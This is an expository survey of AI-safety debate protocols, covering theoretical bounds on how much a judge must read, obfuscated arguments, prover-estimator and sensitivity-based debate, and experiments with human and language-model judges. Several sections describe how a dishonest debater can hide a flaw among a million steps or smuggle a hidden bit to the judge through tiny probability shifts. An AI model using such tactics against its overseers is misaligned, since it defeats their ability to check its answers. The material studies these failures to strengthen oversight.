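Applying the trick a second time saves no further reads. The new judge follows a plan with ℓ reads, and computing the outcome of such a plan can take about 2^ℓ gates. Cross-examining that computation would require about ℓ + 3 reads.

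The main theorem is that the functions f with DQC(f) = O(log n) are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. The "/poly" means that the algorithm receives an advice string along with its input. The string depends only on the input's length n, has length polynomial in n, and doesn't have to be computable. The theorem needs advice because the definition of DQC allows a different judge for every n and doesn't require an algorithm that finds her plan.

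The gate protocol proves one half of the theorem. For the other half, suppose the judge reads at most a × log₂ n bits, for some constant a. Where she reads next can depend on the answers so far, but all her possible reading paths together contain fewer than n^a positions. The debaters can skip every round that none of these paths reads, even if later moves depend on it, because the honest debater can imagine some reply from the opponent in that round and continue as if it had happened. At most n^a rounds remain, and a table of polynomial size can list where the judge reads next after each series of answers. With the table as advice, the debate has polynomial length and a polynomial-time judge, so the problem it decides is in PSPACE/poly.

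Because a judge can have advice built in for each input length, DQC(f) can be 0 even when no algorithm computes f. For example, let f be 1 on every input of length n if program number n halts, and 0 on every input of length n if it doesn't. Computing f would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. But f has the same value on all inputs of length n, so a judge with that value built in doesn't need to read anything. DQC measures how many bits the judge reads, not how anyone found out what the judge's plan should be.

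### Judges who toss coins and read the input for free

An older result appears to let the judge read far fewer bits. *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) proves that a judge who tosses coins can decide every PSPACE problem by reading a constant number of bits of a debate between two debaters, however long the input is.

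This doesn't contradict the lower bound of log₂ n − 3 reads for randomised judges, because the two papers count differently:

| | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Condon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the input | Counts | Free |
| Reading the debate | Counts | Counts |
| How the judge finds the right place | Follows Bob's pointer | Tosses O(log n) coins |
| Errors under best play | None | May accept a false claim, with probability at most 1/2 |
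| Reads for a PSPACE problem | O(log n) | A constant number |

Under the older count, parity needs no debate, since the judge can read all 1,024 input bits and work out the answer herself. The coins also replace the pointer. Naming one place in a long transcript takes about log n bits, which the judge can either read from Bob or generate by tossing coins. Only bits she reads from Bob count as reading.

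If one gate in a million is wrong, a judge who checks a few at random will almost never find it. The debate therefore needs a format in which any lie shows up in many places. Condon and colleagues construct one in two stages.

The construction starts with a game on a logical formula with n variables. Two debaters take turns choosing true or false, one trying to make the formula true and the other trying to make it false. In every round, a debater writes down their replies to all the challenges made so far. If both play honestly, the last two rounds contain a complete set of choices, and the judge uses them to check the formula. A debater who is about to lose can stall by misreporting earlier moves, so that the choices are never complete. The debate therefore continues for many more rounds, and the judge compares a random earlier exchange with the final one. If the debate has g rounds, the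 judge has (g − 3)/2 places to check, and a debater defending a false claim can pass in at most n − 1 of them. With 100 variables and 2,001 rounds, that is at most 99 of 999 places, or a chance of about 10%.

At this stage the judge reads only a few rounds, but each round is long. In the second stage the debaters write their moves in an error-correcting code, which makes any two different moves differ in a large share of their bits. The debater who claims "yes" then adds proofs showing that the judge would have accepted the claim. These proofs rely on the PCP theorem, by which every true claim in NP has a proof that a judge can check by reading a constant number of randomly chosen bits. A false claim may still get through half the time, but ten independent checks of the same debate reduce this to less than 0.1%.

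Without the coins, the judge would always look at the same few bits of the debate for a given input. An algorithm could try all possible values of those bits, so the debate would decide only problems in P.

This format makes the debate longer. Drucker points out in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* that in the original approach, the debaters describe all the previous moves again on every turn. This alone makes the debate grow roughly with the square of its ordinary length, and other steps lengthen it further. His construction keeps the length nearly proportional to the size of the ordinary judge's circuit, and for a circuit with s gates it uses slightly more than log₂ s coin tosses.

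The better measure for an overseer depends on what takes up her time. If two models argue about a million lines of code, reading the code takes most of it, so the newer measure is the better guide. If they argue at great length about a one-page question, she can read the page herself, and the older measure fits better.

### Why a slightly higher lower bound would be a breakthrough

The gate protocol also works in reverse. A function with a small circuit needs few reads, so a proof that some function needs many reads would also prove that it has no small circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that if a problem in NP had a DQC of at least log₂ n + 6, then

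log₂ n + 6 ≤ log₂(size) + 3,

and the problem would need at least 8n gates.

This treats the number of gates as a power of two. Otherwise, the length of Bob's pointer must be rounded up, and the same assumption gives only "more than 4n". One more read, for a total of log₂ n + 7, would give more than 8n.

Circuit complexity has made little progress beyond these targets for specific functions. The best known lower bound for circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates is about 5n. For circuits with all two-input gates, Yianni and Allahyar report that the record was about 3.1n until Mishra and Santhanam reached 4n − O(log n) in November 2026. Yianni and Allahyar prove a bound of about 2.43n for their encoding of 3-SAT, although most complexity theorists expect 3-SAT to need more than any polynomial number of gates.

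The usual method, gate elimination, fixes input bits one after another and counts how many gates become unnecessary. *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (2026) notes that one formal version of this method can't prove bounds above 5n, and that nobody has identified a specific function in NP that requires 10n gates. (OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs of a related conjecture in November 2026, as Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports, but they concern circuits that add and multiply.)

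Almost all functions require the judge to read many bits, but finding a specific example is hard. Once the debaters leave out unread rounds, there are fewer than 2^(2^1010) different debates in which the judge reads at most 1,000 bits, while there are 2^(2^1024) functions of 1,024 bits. Nearly all of these functions would therefore require her to read more than 1,000 bits, so the debate would save her almost no reading. Yet nobody can currently rule out that every problem in NP needs only log₂ n plus six or seven bits.

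### What the theorem assumes

The theorem puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. This hardly matters for parity, since they only have to evaluate 1,023 gates. But in the 3-SAT debate, Bob has to find values that satisfy every clause, which may be infeasible. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* notes that protocols for unbounded debaters can fail when both sides have limited computing power, even if they are equally strong.

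All three parties also have to know the function. When Bob points to gate 700, the judge has to know what kind of gate it is and where its inputs come from, and the theorem's count of bits read doesn't include looking this up. No such circuit exists for a question like "Is this research plan safe?" If the answer depends on a person's judgment, Alice can't write out the gates that produce it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many reads are necessary when the judge is a language model or another system whose workings the debaters don't know, or when the protocol includes questions to a human.

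Finally, the analysis assumes that the judge never makes a mistake. If she misread each bit with a probability of 1%, she would get all 13 reads of the parity debate right only 88% of the time. If her mistakes were independent, reading every bit three times and taking the majority would raise this to 99.6%, but would require 39 reads. But if she misunderstands a particular kind of step, she will misjudge it all three times, and a dishonest debater who knows this can put the lie in such a step.

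## Debates between models with limited computing power

The log n reading bound depends on Bob finding any error Alice makes, but with limited computing power he may know there is an error and still be unable to find it. Newer protocols try to let the honest side win anyway, each under its own conditions.

### An error that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), illustrate the obfuscated arguments problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that a security company published as a factoring challenge. A fast test proves that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal any factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime after all. She picks a number X and argues that there are no factors below X and none between X and the number's square root. Bob knows that one of these two claims is false, but he can't tell which. If he always could, he would be able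 to keep halving the range and find a factor in about 1,024 steps. (The earlier debate about counting primes worked because Bob knew the right count for each half.)

Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would succeed. Bob could explain to the judge that testing a number is easy but factoring it is hard, so his failure to find the factor is no evidence for Alice's claim. Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe for tricks that are harder to expose.

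Suppose Alice wants to defend a false statement F. She picks a statement A that neither debater can decide and that is equally likely to be true or false. She then makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since F is false, exactly one of the two claims is false: claim 1 if A is false, and claim 2 if A is true. Bob can't say which one because he can't decide whether A is true.

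If the debate moves to claim 1, Alice picks another undecidable statement, B, and splits the claim again:

- If B is true, then A is true.
- If "B implies A" is true, then A is true.

If A is true, both of these are true. If A is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on B. She can split claim 2 in the same way. Each split doubles the number of steps but leaves exactly one false step. After 20 levels there are 1,048,576 steps, and a debate that follows a single random path has about a one in a million chance of ending at the false one.

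An honest argument can look the same to the judge as a dishonest one. Suppose Alice's conclusion is true and rests on a million correct steps. A dishonest Bob can say that there is an error somewhere but that he can't find it. The judge can't settle the matter by checking a step, because that step would almost certainly be correct even if Alice's argument were dishonest.

The problem appeared in experiments with human debaters, even after the team added cross-examination. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, dishonest debaters could construct such arguments for every physics question they studied. Honest arguments were not much easier to check. Two unfinished ones already had about 30 steps each, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a step to side with the honest debater.

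A reader of their post suggests that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. But an expert's reasons for suspecting this may be hard to explain. A physicist who has solved many similar problems may feel that an approach will get messy, and a judge without that experience can't check that feeling.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if searching it at random would expose a flaw. The argument must be either short enough to search or robust enough to remain valid unless it contains many flaws. In complexity terms, debaters who run in polynomial time can establish only claims in MA, far short of the PSPACE and NEXP of the earlier theorems. MA resembles NP, except that the check may use random numbers and occasionally go wrong.

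### Writing out the whole argument

If the argument is short enough, the debaters can write it all down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues developed this approach in 2023 and called it doubly-efficient debate. The debaters need only polynomial time, and the judge needs much less.

One of their examples is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The researcher plans to collect the studies, drop any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured exam performance after at least six weeks, and run a statistical analysis. Some steps are mechanical, while others, such as deciding whether a study is clearly flawed, require human judgment. If people always gave the same answer to the same question, the debaters could use the second form of cross-examination described earlier, in which Alice writes out every step and Bob points to one alleged error. The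 judge checks that step, consulting a person when it requires human judgment.

Bob can redo the work and compare the results, so he never has to search for a hidden error. If the plan takes T steps, an honest debater's work grows only as T × log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of questions people answer is constant, however long the plan is.

If the debaters repeatedly halve the computation instead, the number of human judgments is still constant, but the judge has to read several complete records of the computer's memory.

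People don't always agree, so a second version works with probabilities. Alice might state that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in a particular study. More generally, the protocol treats the plan as a computation that writes one bit per step:

1. Alice states the probability that the next bit is 1.
2. The debaters generate a random number together, using independent copies as described earlier, and this number settles the bit according to Alice's probability.
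3. Bob compares her figure with his own estimate. If they differ by 1/(2d) or more, he stops the debate and challenges her.
4. After a challenge, the judge collects fresh human judgments on that step. Alice loses if her figure is off by 1/(4d) or more, and wins otherwise.
5. If Bob never challenges her, the last bit is the verdict.

Here d is 150 × K, rounded up. K measures how strongly small errors add up. If every probability in the computation is off by at most δ, the probability that the computation outputs "yes" is off by at most K × δ. The honest side wins with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate raises that probability.

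The number of human judgments grows with K² but not with the number of steps, T, so it stays constant if K does. Even with K = 1, however, Alice's figure has to be within 1/600 of the poll, and in the published proof the judge collects about 20 million judgments on the disputed step. A tighter analysis could probably reduce this. The protocol saves effort only if K is much smaller than the square root of T, but for some computations K grows in proportion to T.

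The main limitation of doubly-efficient debate is that somebody must be able to write an argument that a patient person could check from beginning to end. For a large piece of software, Alice would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any criticism in advance. Barnes and Christiano note that experts are often justified in being 90% sure of an answer without being able to write an argument that would make a layperson 90% sure; doubly-efficient debate doesn't help in these cases.

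The theorem also assumes that both debaters can predict human judgments very accurately. It allows for random disagreement between people, but not for mistakes they share. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if human judgment is wrong on some set of questions.

### Giving probabilities instead of finding the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) lets the debaters split up a claim without writing everything out. Alice, the prover, splits the claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the false sub-claim and only has to say how likely each one is to be true.

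1. Alice answers the question "yes" or "no", and Bob gives a probability for "yes".
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a small number of sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities provides a set of answers to the sub-claims, and an agreed rule works out what they imply for the original claim. Alice gains points if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses points if it differs in the other direction.
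5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with it. At the last level, a human judgment takes the place of the random draw.

Alice also gets a small reward at the start if a random draw from Bob's first probability matches her answer.

Suppose Alice claims that a composite number is prime. She splits the possible factors up to its square root into ten intervals and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows that the number is composite and, for simplicity, that exactly one interval contains a factor, but not which one. He gives Alice's original claim a probability of 0. Since he considers each interval equally likely to contain the factor, he gives each of her ten sub-claims a probability of 0.9.

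To keep the example short, suppose the judge can now settle any of these sub-claims directly. If Alice picks one and says that 0.9 is too low, she gains 0.1 points the nine times out of ten that she is right and loses 0.9 points the one time she is wrong. On average she gains nothing, because she has no better idea than Bob where the factor is. In the original form of debate, Bob would have lost nine times out of ten.

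A dishonest Bob can use the same ten probabilities against a true argument. If the number is prime, his probability for the original claim is off by 1, the largest possible error, but his probability for each sub-claim is off by only 0.1. At the next level he can spread that error over ten more sub-claims, each off by only 0.01. Alice knows the right answers, but the errors she can point to get smaller at each level.

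She therefore needs an argument in which Bob can't spread an error so thinly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, at every step and for every ε, the conclusion is wrong with a probability of at most ρ × ε whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with a probability of at most ε. A claim that depends on all ten of its sub-claims being true has a ρ of 10. A majority vote with two thirds in favour has a ρ of 4, for reasons explained with the next protocol. If ρ is small, a large error in the conclusion requires a fairly large error in at least one sub-claim, which Alice can pursue. The points at stake also grow by a factor of ρ at each level, which makes up for the shrinking errors.

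If Alice can answer every sub-claim and her argument is stable, her expected score is at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob, where d is the number of levels. For ρ = 4 and five levels, this minimum is 1/4,096, so training would have to respond to a very small advantage.

If the argument isn't stable, Alice may lose even though her answer is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish a true unstable argument from a false one. The protocol protects against a dishonest Alice whether or not the argument is stable.

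However, that protection is weaker than in ordinary debate in two ways. It holds on average over many questions, so Alice may still gain from a false answer to some of them. Bob's strategy also depends on Alice's, because the proof fixes Alice and then adjusts Bob's probabilities until she can't, on average, tell them apart from the true answers. This suits a game in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then chooses his best reply. A stable outcome of such a game is called a Stackelberg equilibrium. Alice answers nearly all questions correctly in every such equilibrium, provided she can nearly always give stable arguments whose sub-claims she can answer.

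Bob also needs more computing power than Alice. The bound on his work contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in each split, because he has to represent a probability for every combination of answers. For ten sub-claims, this factor is about a billion, so the guarantee is practical only for small splits.

The first version of this protocol, from 2025, had an error in its main theorem. That version defined stability using conditional probabilities (the probability of one sub-claim given the answers to others). The corrected version, from July 2026, uses the probability of each sub-claim by itself.

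### Checking one sub-claim at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, from October 2026, drops Bob's probabilities and has him choose a sub-claim at random. In its example, a research agent claims that a statistical assumption is justified. The parties agree in advance that the claim is true if most published papers on the topic are correct and support it. Each sub-claim is that one particular paper is correct and supports the claim.

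Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them, two thirds, are supportive. If her overall claim is false, at most 49 are supportive, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, the chance that she is wrong about it is at least 17/66, or about one quarter. For a large number of papers, the minimum chance is (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4, because she counts two thirds of all papers as supportive and is wrong about at least a sixth of all papers. The protocol expresses this as ρ = 4.

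Suppose she says that only 50 of the 99 papers are supportive. A single false sub-claim would overturn the majority, so a random check may have only a 1-in-50 chance of catching it. Bob would have to check all 50 to be certain.

The same reasoning works for any number of supportive papers. The last column of the table shows ρ³, the average number of debates needed to catch a false claim if the argument has three levels with the same ρ at each.

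| Papers that Alice counts as supportive | False ones needed to overturn the majority | ρ | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 1.98 | 8 |
| 75 | 26 | 2.88 | 24 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.88 | 59 |
| 60 | 11 | 5.45 | 162 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |

The general definition of ρ covers any rule for combining sub-claims. Call a set of sub-claims sensitive if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse the conclusion. If her conclusion is wrong, her false answers must form a sensitive set. Bob gives each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ of 0 or more, so that the weights in every sensitive set add up to at least 1. Among all the ways of doing this, he looks for the one with the smallest total weight:

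ρ = minimum of t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q.

This minimum is the fractional block sensitivity. He then picks sub-claim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. Since Alice's false answers have total weight at least 1, he picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. In the example with 66 supportive papers, each of those papers gets weight 1/17 and the others get 0, so the total is 66/17.

The value of ρ depends on Alice's answers as well as on the rule. Suppose a contract is valid only if all 30 of its clauses are. If Alice says it is valid, she is wrong if any one clause is invalid, so every clause needs a weight of 1 and ρ is 30. If she says it is invalid because of clause 7 alone, her conclusion can be wrong only if she is wrong about clause 7, so that clause gets all the weight and ρ is 1.

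The protocol uses ρ as a limit that the parties set beforehand:

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits the claim into sub-claims and answers each of them. Her answers must imply her answer to the claim.
3. Bob calculates the fractional block sensitivity. If it is above the limit, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random with the probabilities above, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 with it.
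5. After d levels, a person judges the remaining claim. Alice wins if her answer agrees with that judgment.

If Alice's first answer is wrong, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance at each level of moving to another false answer. After d levels, he has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of reaching a false answer at the bottom, unless she has already lost. For ρ = 4 and five levels, this minimum is 1 in 1,024, and 4,714 debates are enough to catch her with a probability of 99%. If each split had 99 sub-claims, checking everything would take about 9.5 billion judgments.

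An honest Alice always wins if she can answer every sub-claim and stay within the limit. A single loss is therefore enough to reject a model's answer if the model can do both. Bob needs to know how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims, but not which of them are false.

This gives stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate for the same class of arguments. The guarantees hold for each question, not just on average. Honest play is also a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the other debater does, so Bob doesn't have to adapt to a particular Alice.

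The guarantee assumes that the rule for combining sub-claims is correct. If journals publish mostly favourable results, Alice may be able to prove that most papers support a false claim. The judge would then apply the agreed rule correctly and still reach a false conclusion.

### Why fewer checks are not enough

No other method of checking the same argument can do much better if it learns about human judgments only by asking for them one at a time. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves this for an argument that has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ at every split. To be right with a probability of at least 1 − ε, whatever the human judgments are, a checker must look up at least

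(1 − 2ε) × ρ^d

of them. For ρ = 4, five levels and a 99% success rate, this is at least 1,004 judgments, compared with the 4,714 debates above.

The proof compares two nearly identical cases. In the first, with one level, 66 of 99 papers are supportive and Alice's claim is true. In the second, an adversary picks 17 of the 66 at random and changes the judgment on each, which makes the claim false. The chance that any one look finds a changed judgment is at most 17 in 66. With more levels, the adversary reverses a paper's status by changing a small random share of the sub-claims beneath it, and reverses each of those in the same way, down to the bottom level. There, the chance that one look finds a changed judgment falls to 1/ρ^d.

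The proof assumes conditions that strongly favor the checker. Bob is honest and works with the judge, they can see the full structure of the argument, and they can ask Alice any questions. But the proof also assumes that the judgments at the bottom of the argument are all about different questions. If they were all about the same question, one answer would settle the whole argument. The proof also covers only one way of splitting up a claim, so Alice may be able to reduce the effort required by finding a more robust argument.

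The lower bound counts the human judgments that Bob looks up or predicts for himself as well as those the judge uses. It is therefore compatible with doubly-efficient debate, where the judge needs only a constant number of human judgments because Bob goes through the whole argument and shows the judge only the step that fails.

The bound explains why the logical recipe for obfuscated arguments is so effective. Each claim in these arguments depends on two sub-claims that must both be true, so ρ is 2 at every level. With 20 levels, ρ^d is 2^20, or 1,048,576, which is the number of steps at the bottom level. Random checking therefore takes no less work than checking every step, and the lower bound shows that no other questioning of this kind can do much better.

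The remaining way around the problem is to relax the assumption that human judgment is a black box. A single model can convince a weak judge of any true PSPACE claim, but the methods for doing so need the code of the computation, and nobody has such code for a person's judgment. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* considers it implausible that anyone could adapt these methods directly, but leaves open whether some weaker form of access would help. It also asks whether a protocol could use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, which would let him exploit the limits on her computing power.

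### What a debater can convey while winning honestly

These guarantees all concern the verdict. Holland and colleagues ask what else the judge learns from a debate that reaches the right verdict. In their example, Alice has to show that a bridge is unsafe, which is true. She also wants the judge to believe that poor maintenance caused the damage, although nobody has asked about the cause. Many pieces of evidence would prove that the bridge is unsafe, so she can choose the ones that suggest poor maintenance.

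In the randomised version of doubly-efficient debate, Alice can convey an unrelated bit, such as whether there was neglect, through the probabilities she reports. She adds a small amount Δ to each honest estimate if the bit is 1 and subtracts Δ if it is 0. If Δ is below 1/(16d), her chance of winning stays within about 1.4 percentage points of what the computation would give.

With K = 1, d is 150 and Alice can shift each figure by 1/2,500, or 0.04 percentage points. If every step of the computation is a fair coin toss, she can report a probability of 0.5004 or 0.4996 throughout, depending on her hidden bit. After a hundred steps, the judge can't tell which she is using. After 6.25 million steps, the expected number of 1s is 2,500 above or below half, while the actual count typically varies by about 1,250 from chance. A judge who checks whether more than half the bits are 1s can then infer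 the hidden bit correctly about 98% of the time.

In general, the information revealed grows at least in proportion to Δ² × T, until it reaches a fixed share of all there is to reveal. (One passage in the paper gives Δ × T, but the theorem and its proof give Δ² × T.) The result assumes that no step is nearly certain, because Alice can only slightly shift a probability that is close to 0 or 1.

A challenge can reveal the hidden bit even faster. If Alice bases her estimates on 100 samples, an honest estimate is a whole number of hundredths, such as 0.50. If she shifted it by 0.003, she would report 0.503 or 0.497. When Bob challenges such an estimate, the judge sees it and can read the bit from the last digit.

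Alice can also convey extra information without changing any figures. Suppose she has to find one marked item in a list, and one half of the list contains three times as many marked items as the other. If she searches at random, the item she reports comes from the half with more marked items three times out of four, so her answer is evidence of which half that is. She can strengthen this evidence by searching that half more often, and every answer will still be correct.

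These results measure how much information the debate contains about the hidden bit. They don't show that a judge would notice that information or draw the conclusion Alice wants. To decode the coin tosses, for example, the judge would have to know what to count. The bridge example is more worrying because a person might absorb the suggestion of neglect without decoding anything, but Holland and colleagues did not test this on people.

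The remedy lets Bob also challenge the average error over the last W steps. Random errors mostly cancel out over many steps, while a constant shift doesn't, so the judge can use a threshold that is smaller by a factor of √W. If Alice's shift is at least 1/(d√W), her chance of winning drops to at most 1/150. An honest Alice with a true claim still wins with probability at least 3/5.

A window of 278 steps is long enough for the shift of 1/2,500, but the judge now has to collect human judgments on every step in the window. With the protocol's constants, that comes to about 12 billion judgments if every step involves human judgment, compared with 20 million for an ordinary challenge.

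Alice could respond by using a smaller shift in a longer debate. She could also shift her figures up in odd-numbered steps and down in even-numbered ones for one value of the bit, and the reverse for the other. Each step would then reveal as much as before, but the average error would stay near zero, so Bob would find nothing with his new challenge.

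## Experiments with judges who see only part of the evidence

The proofs behind these protocols describe ideal debaters and judges. Researchers have also tested debate with real ones, often in experiments where the debaters can see evidence that the judge cannot.

### Four or six pixels of an image

Irving and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2018. The judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit after seeing only a few of the image's 784 pixels. They trained it on randomly chosen pixels from the pen strokes. It identified the right digit 48.2% of the time with four random pixels and 59.4% with six.

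Both debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing one pixel from the pen strokes, and they could choose the pixels but not lie about them. The judge, a classifier, then scored the two digits, and the debater whose digit scored higher won. A search program chose each move by trying 10,000 continuations against the judge.

| Pixels the judge sees | Random pixels | Debate, liar names a digit first | Debate, liar names no digit |
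|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

The last two columns show how often the honest debater won. If the liar has to name a digit first, the honest debater can pick pixels that count against that digit. Otherwise the same few pixels have to rule out all nine false digits.

The dishonest debater succeeded most often when passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. An 8 has ink where a 5 is blank, but the rules let debaters reveal only pixels with ink, so the honest debater couldn't show the blank space. The teacher who could show only members of a set had the same limitation.

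The experiment is a literal test of a judge with limited reads, because the judge sees only six pixels of the input. Debate query complexity would also count the bits that tell the judge where each pixel is. Specifying one of 784 positions takes ten bits, so locating six pixels would take 60 bits, not counting the bits for how dark each one is.

Irving and colleagues also built a version for people, in which the hidden image shows a cat or a dog. The debaters can say anything, but each may reveal only one pixel during the debate. If Alice claims that a spot is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal that pixel and win, so by not revealing it he admits that she is right. The option to reveal a single pixel therefore supports many claims. They found lying extremely difficult, but had played the game only informally.

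### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

In an early experiment, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave people written arguments for a right and a wrong answer, followed by counter-arguments. The debates didn't help people choose the right answer, and neither had single arguments in earlier research.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported the first success. The questions were about science fiction stories, each roughly 27,700 characters long, which the debaters could read and the judge could not. In each round a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The software marked genuine quotations, so the judge could trust those even if she trusted nothing else. She could question the debaters and decided when to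 stop. Most of the debaters were students from New York University's debate team.

Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which one expert argues alone and the judge questions him. They told the consultant to defend the wrong answer half the time. This imitates a bad case of training on human ratings, in which the raters can't tell true answers from false ones that sound true. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that consultancy also resembles ordinary use, where a person must decide whether to accept one model's answer.

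Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, repeated the comparison with language models as debaters. The debating model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the researchers used the one that another model rated most persuasive. They also measured how well judges did with only the question and the two answers.

| Debaters or consultant | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | No help |
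|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | 84% | 74% | not measured |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | 78% | 80% | not measured |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | Language model | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Debate was no better than consultancy with GPT-4, partly because GPT-4 was unconvincing when it defended wrong answers. When it acted as a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time if it defended the right one. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the mistaken verdicts with human consultants, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

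When Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive, judges became more accurate, but making consultants more persuasive had the opposite effect. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) gives several reasons why consultancy is weak: the judge doesn't learn how strong the other answer is, can't compare the two cases side by side, and is easier to exploit when nobody objects.

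Khan and colleagues also tested how much the verified quotations mattered. Language-model judges did worse when debaters could only argue, and best when they could only quote. The arguments gave the dishonest side more room to mislead. Much of the benefit of debate in these experiments therefore depended on evidence that the debaters couldn't fake. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without such evidence, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right.

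### Whether the judge's own questions help

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, human judges were equally accurate whether they asked the debaters questions during the debate or only read the finished transcript. Language-model judges became less accurate when a model asked questions on the judge's behalf. The result for people surprised Khan and colleagues, since questions let a judge steer the debate towards whatever she is unsure about. Questions may not have helped because the opposing debater, who has read the story, already knows better than the judge what to challenge.

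Michael and colleagues let every judge ask questions, so their results can't show what the questions added. They found that careful questioning sometimes got a dishonest consultant to reveal the decisive evidence. In Khan and colleagues' tests with language models, longer consultancies made judges more accurate, possibly because questioning made them less ready to agree. Questions may therefore matter more when there is no opponent to raise objections.

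### Does a hidden text resemble a gap in ability?

An overseer of a very capable model may have all the evidence and still not understand it. Hiding a story from a judge doesn't reproduce this problem, because a single quotation can settle a question about a story but can't make a difficult proof easy to follow. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, call the restriction artificial and argue that experiments should also include gaps between judge and model in reasoning and other skills.

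Irving and colleagues chose the design because AI systems in 2018 were weaker than people at most tasks, so the researchers couldn't build debaters that reasoned better than the judge. Instead, they used debaters that knew more. Fiction also gives the experimenter control, because judges can rarely guess the answer from what they already know. And people often have to judge claims without seeing the sources, as *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) notes in defence of a similar design with claims about COVID-19. The design is therefore a fair test of whether debate brings out relevant evidence, but a poor test of whether it helps a judge follow reasoning too difficult for her.

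Kenton and colleagues tested both kinds of gap on nine tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters and four language models as judges. When the judges couldn't see a text, all but the weakest did better with debate than without help. But all four did best when they read the text themselves.

The benefit of debate mostly disappeared on mathematics, science and logic questions where nothing was hidden from the judge. Debate helped GPT-3.5 and made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. The weakest judge did worse with debate, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself.

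Debate still beat consultancy on every task, but Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. They also looked at cases where the consultant defended the answer it would have chosen itself. On the tasks with a hidden text, it chose correctly 88% of the time, so a judge who always agreed would have been right just as often. Consultancy gave more accurate verdicts than debate in these cases, but the judges agreed with the consultant about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In debate they were much better at noticing a wrong choice, which matters more if the verdicts will be used to train the model.

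### Debate with current models and nothing hidden

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from coloured grids. The judge saw both the problem and the proposed solution. The critic was the same model as the proposer and could agree or disagree with the solution. In the comparison, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

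The last column of the table shows how much the critic improved the judge's verdicts, on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
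| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

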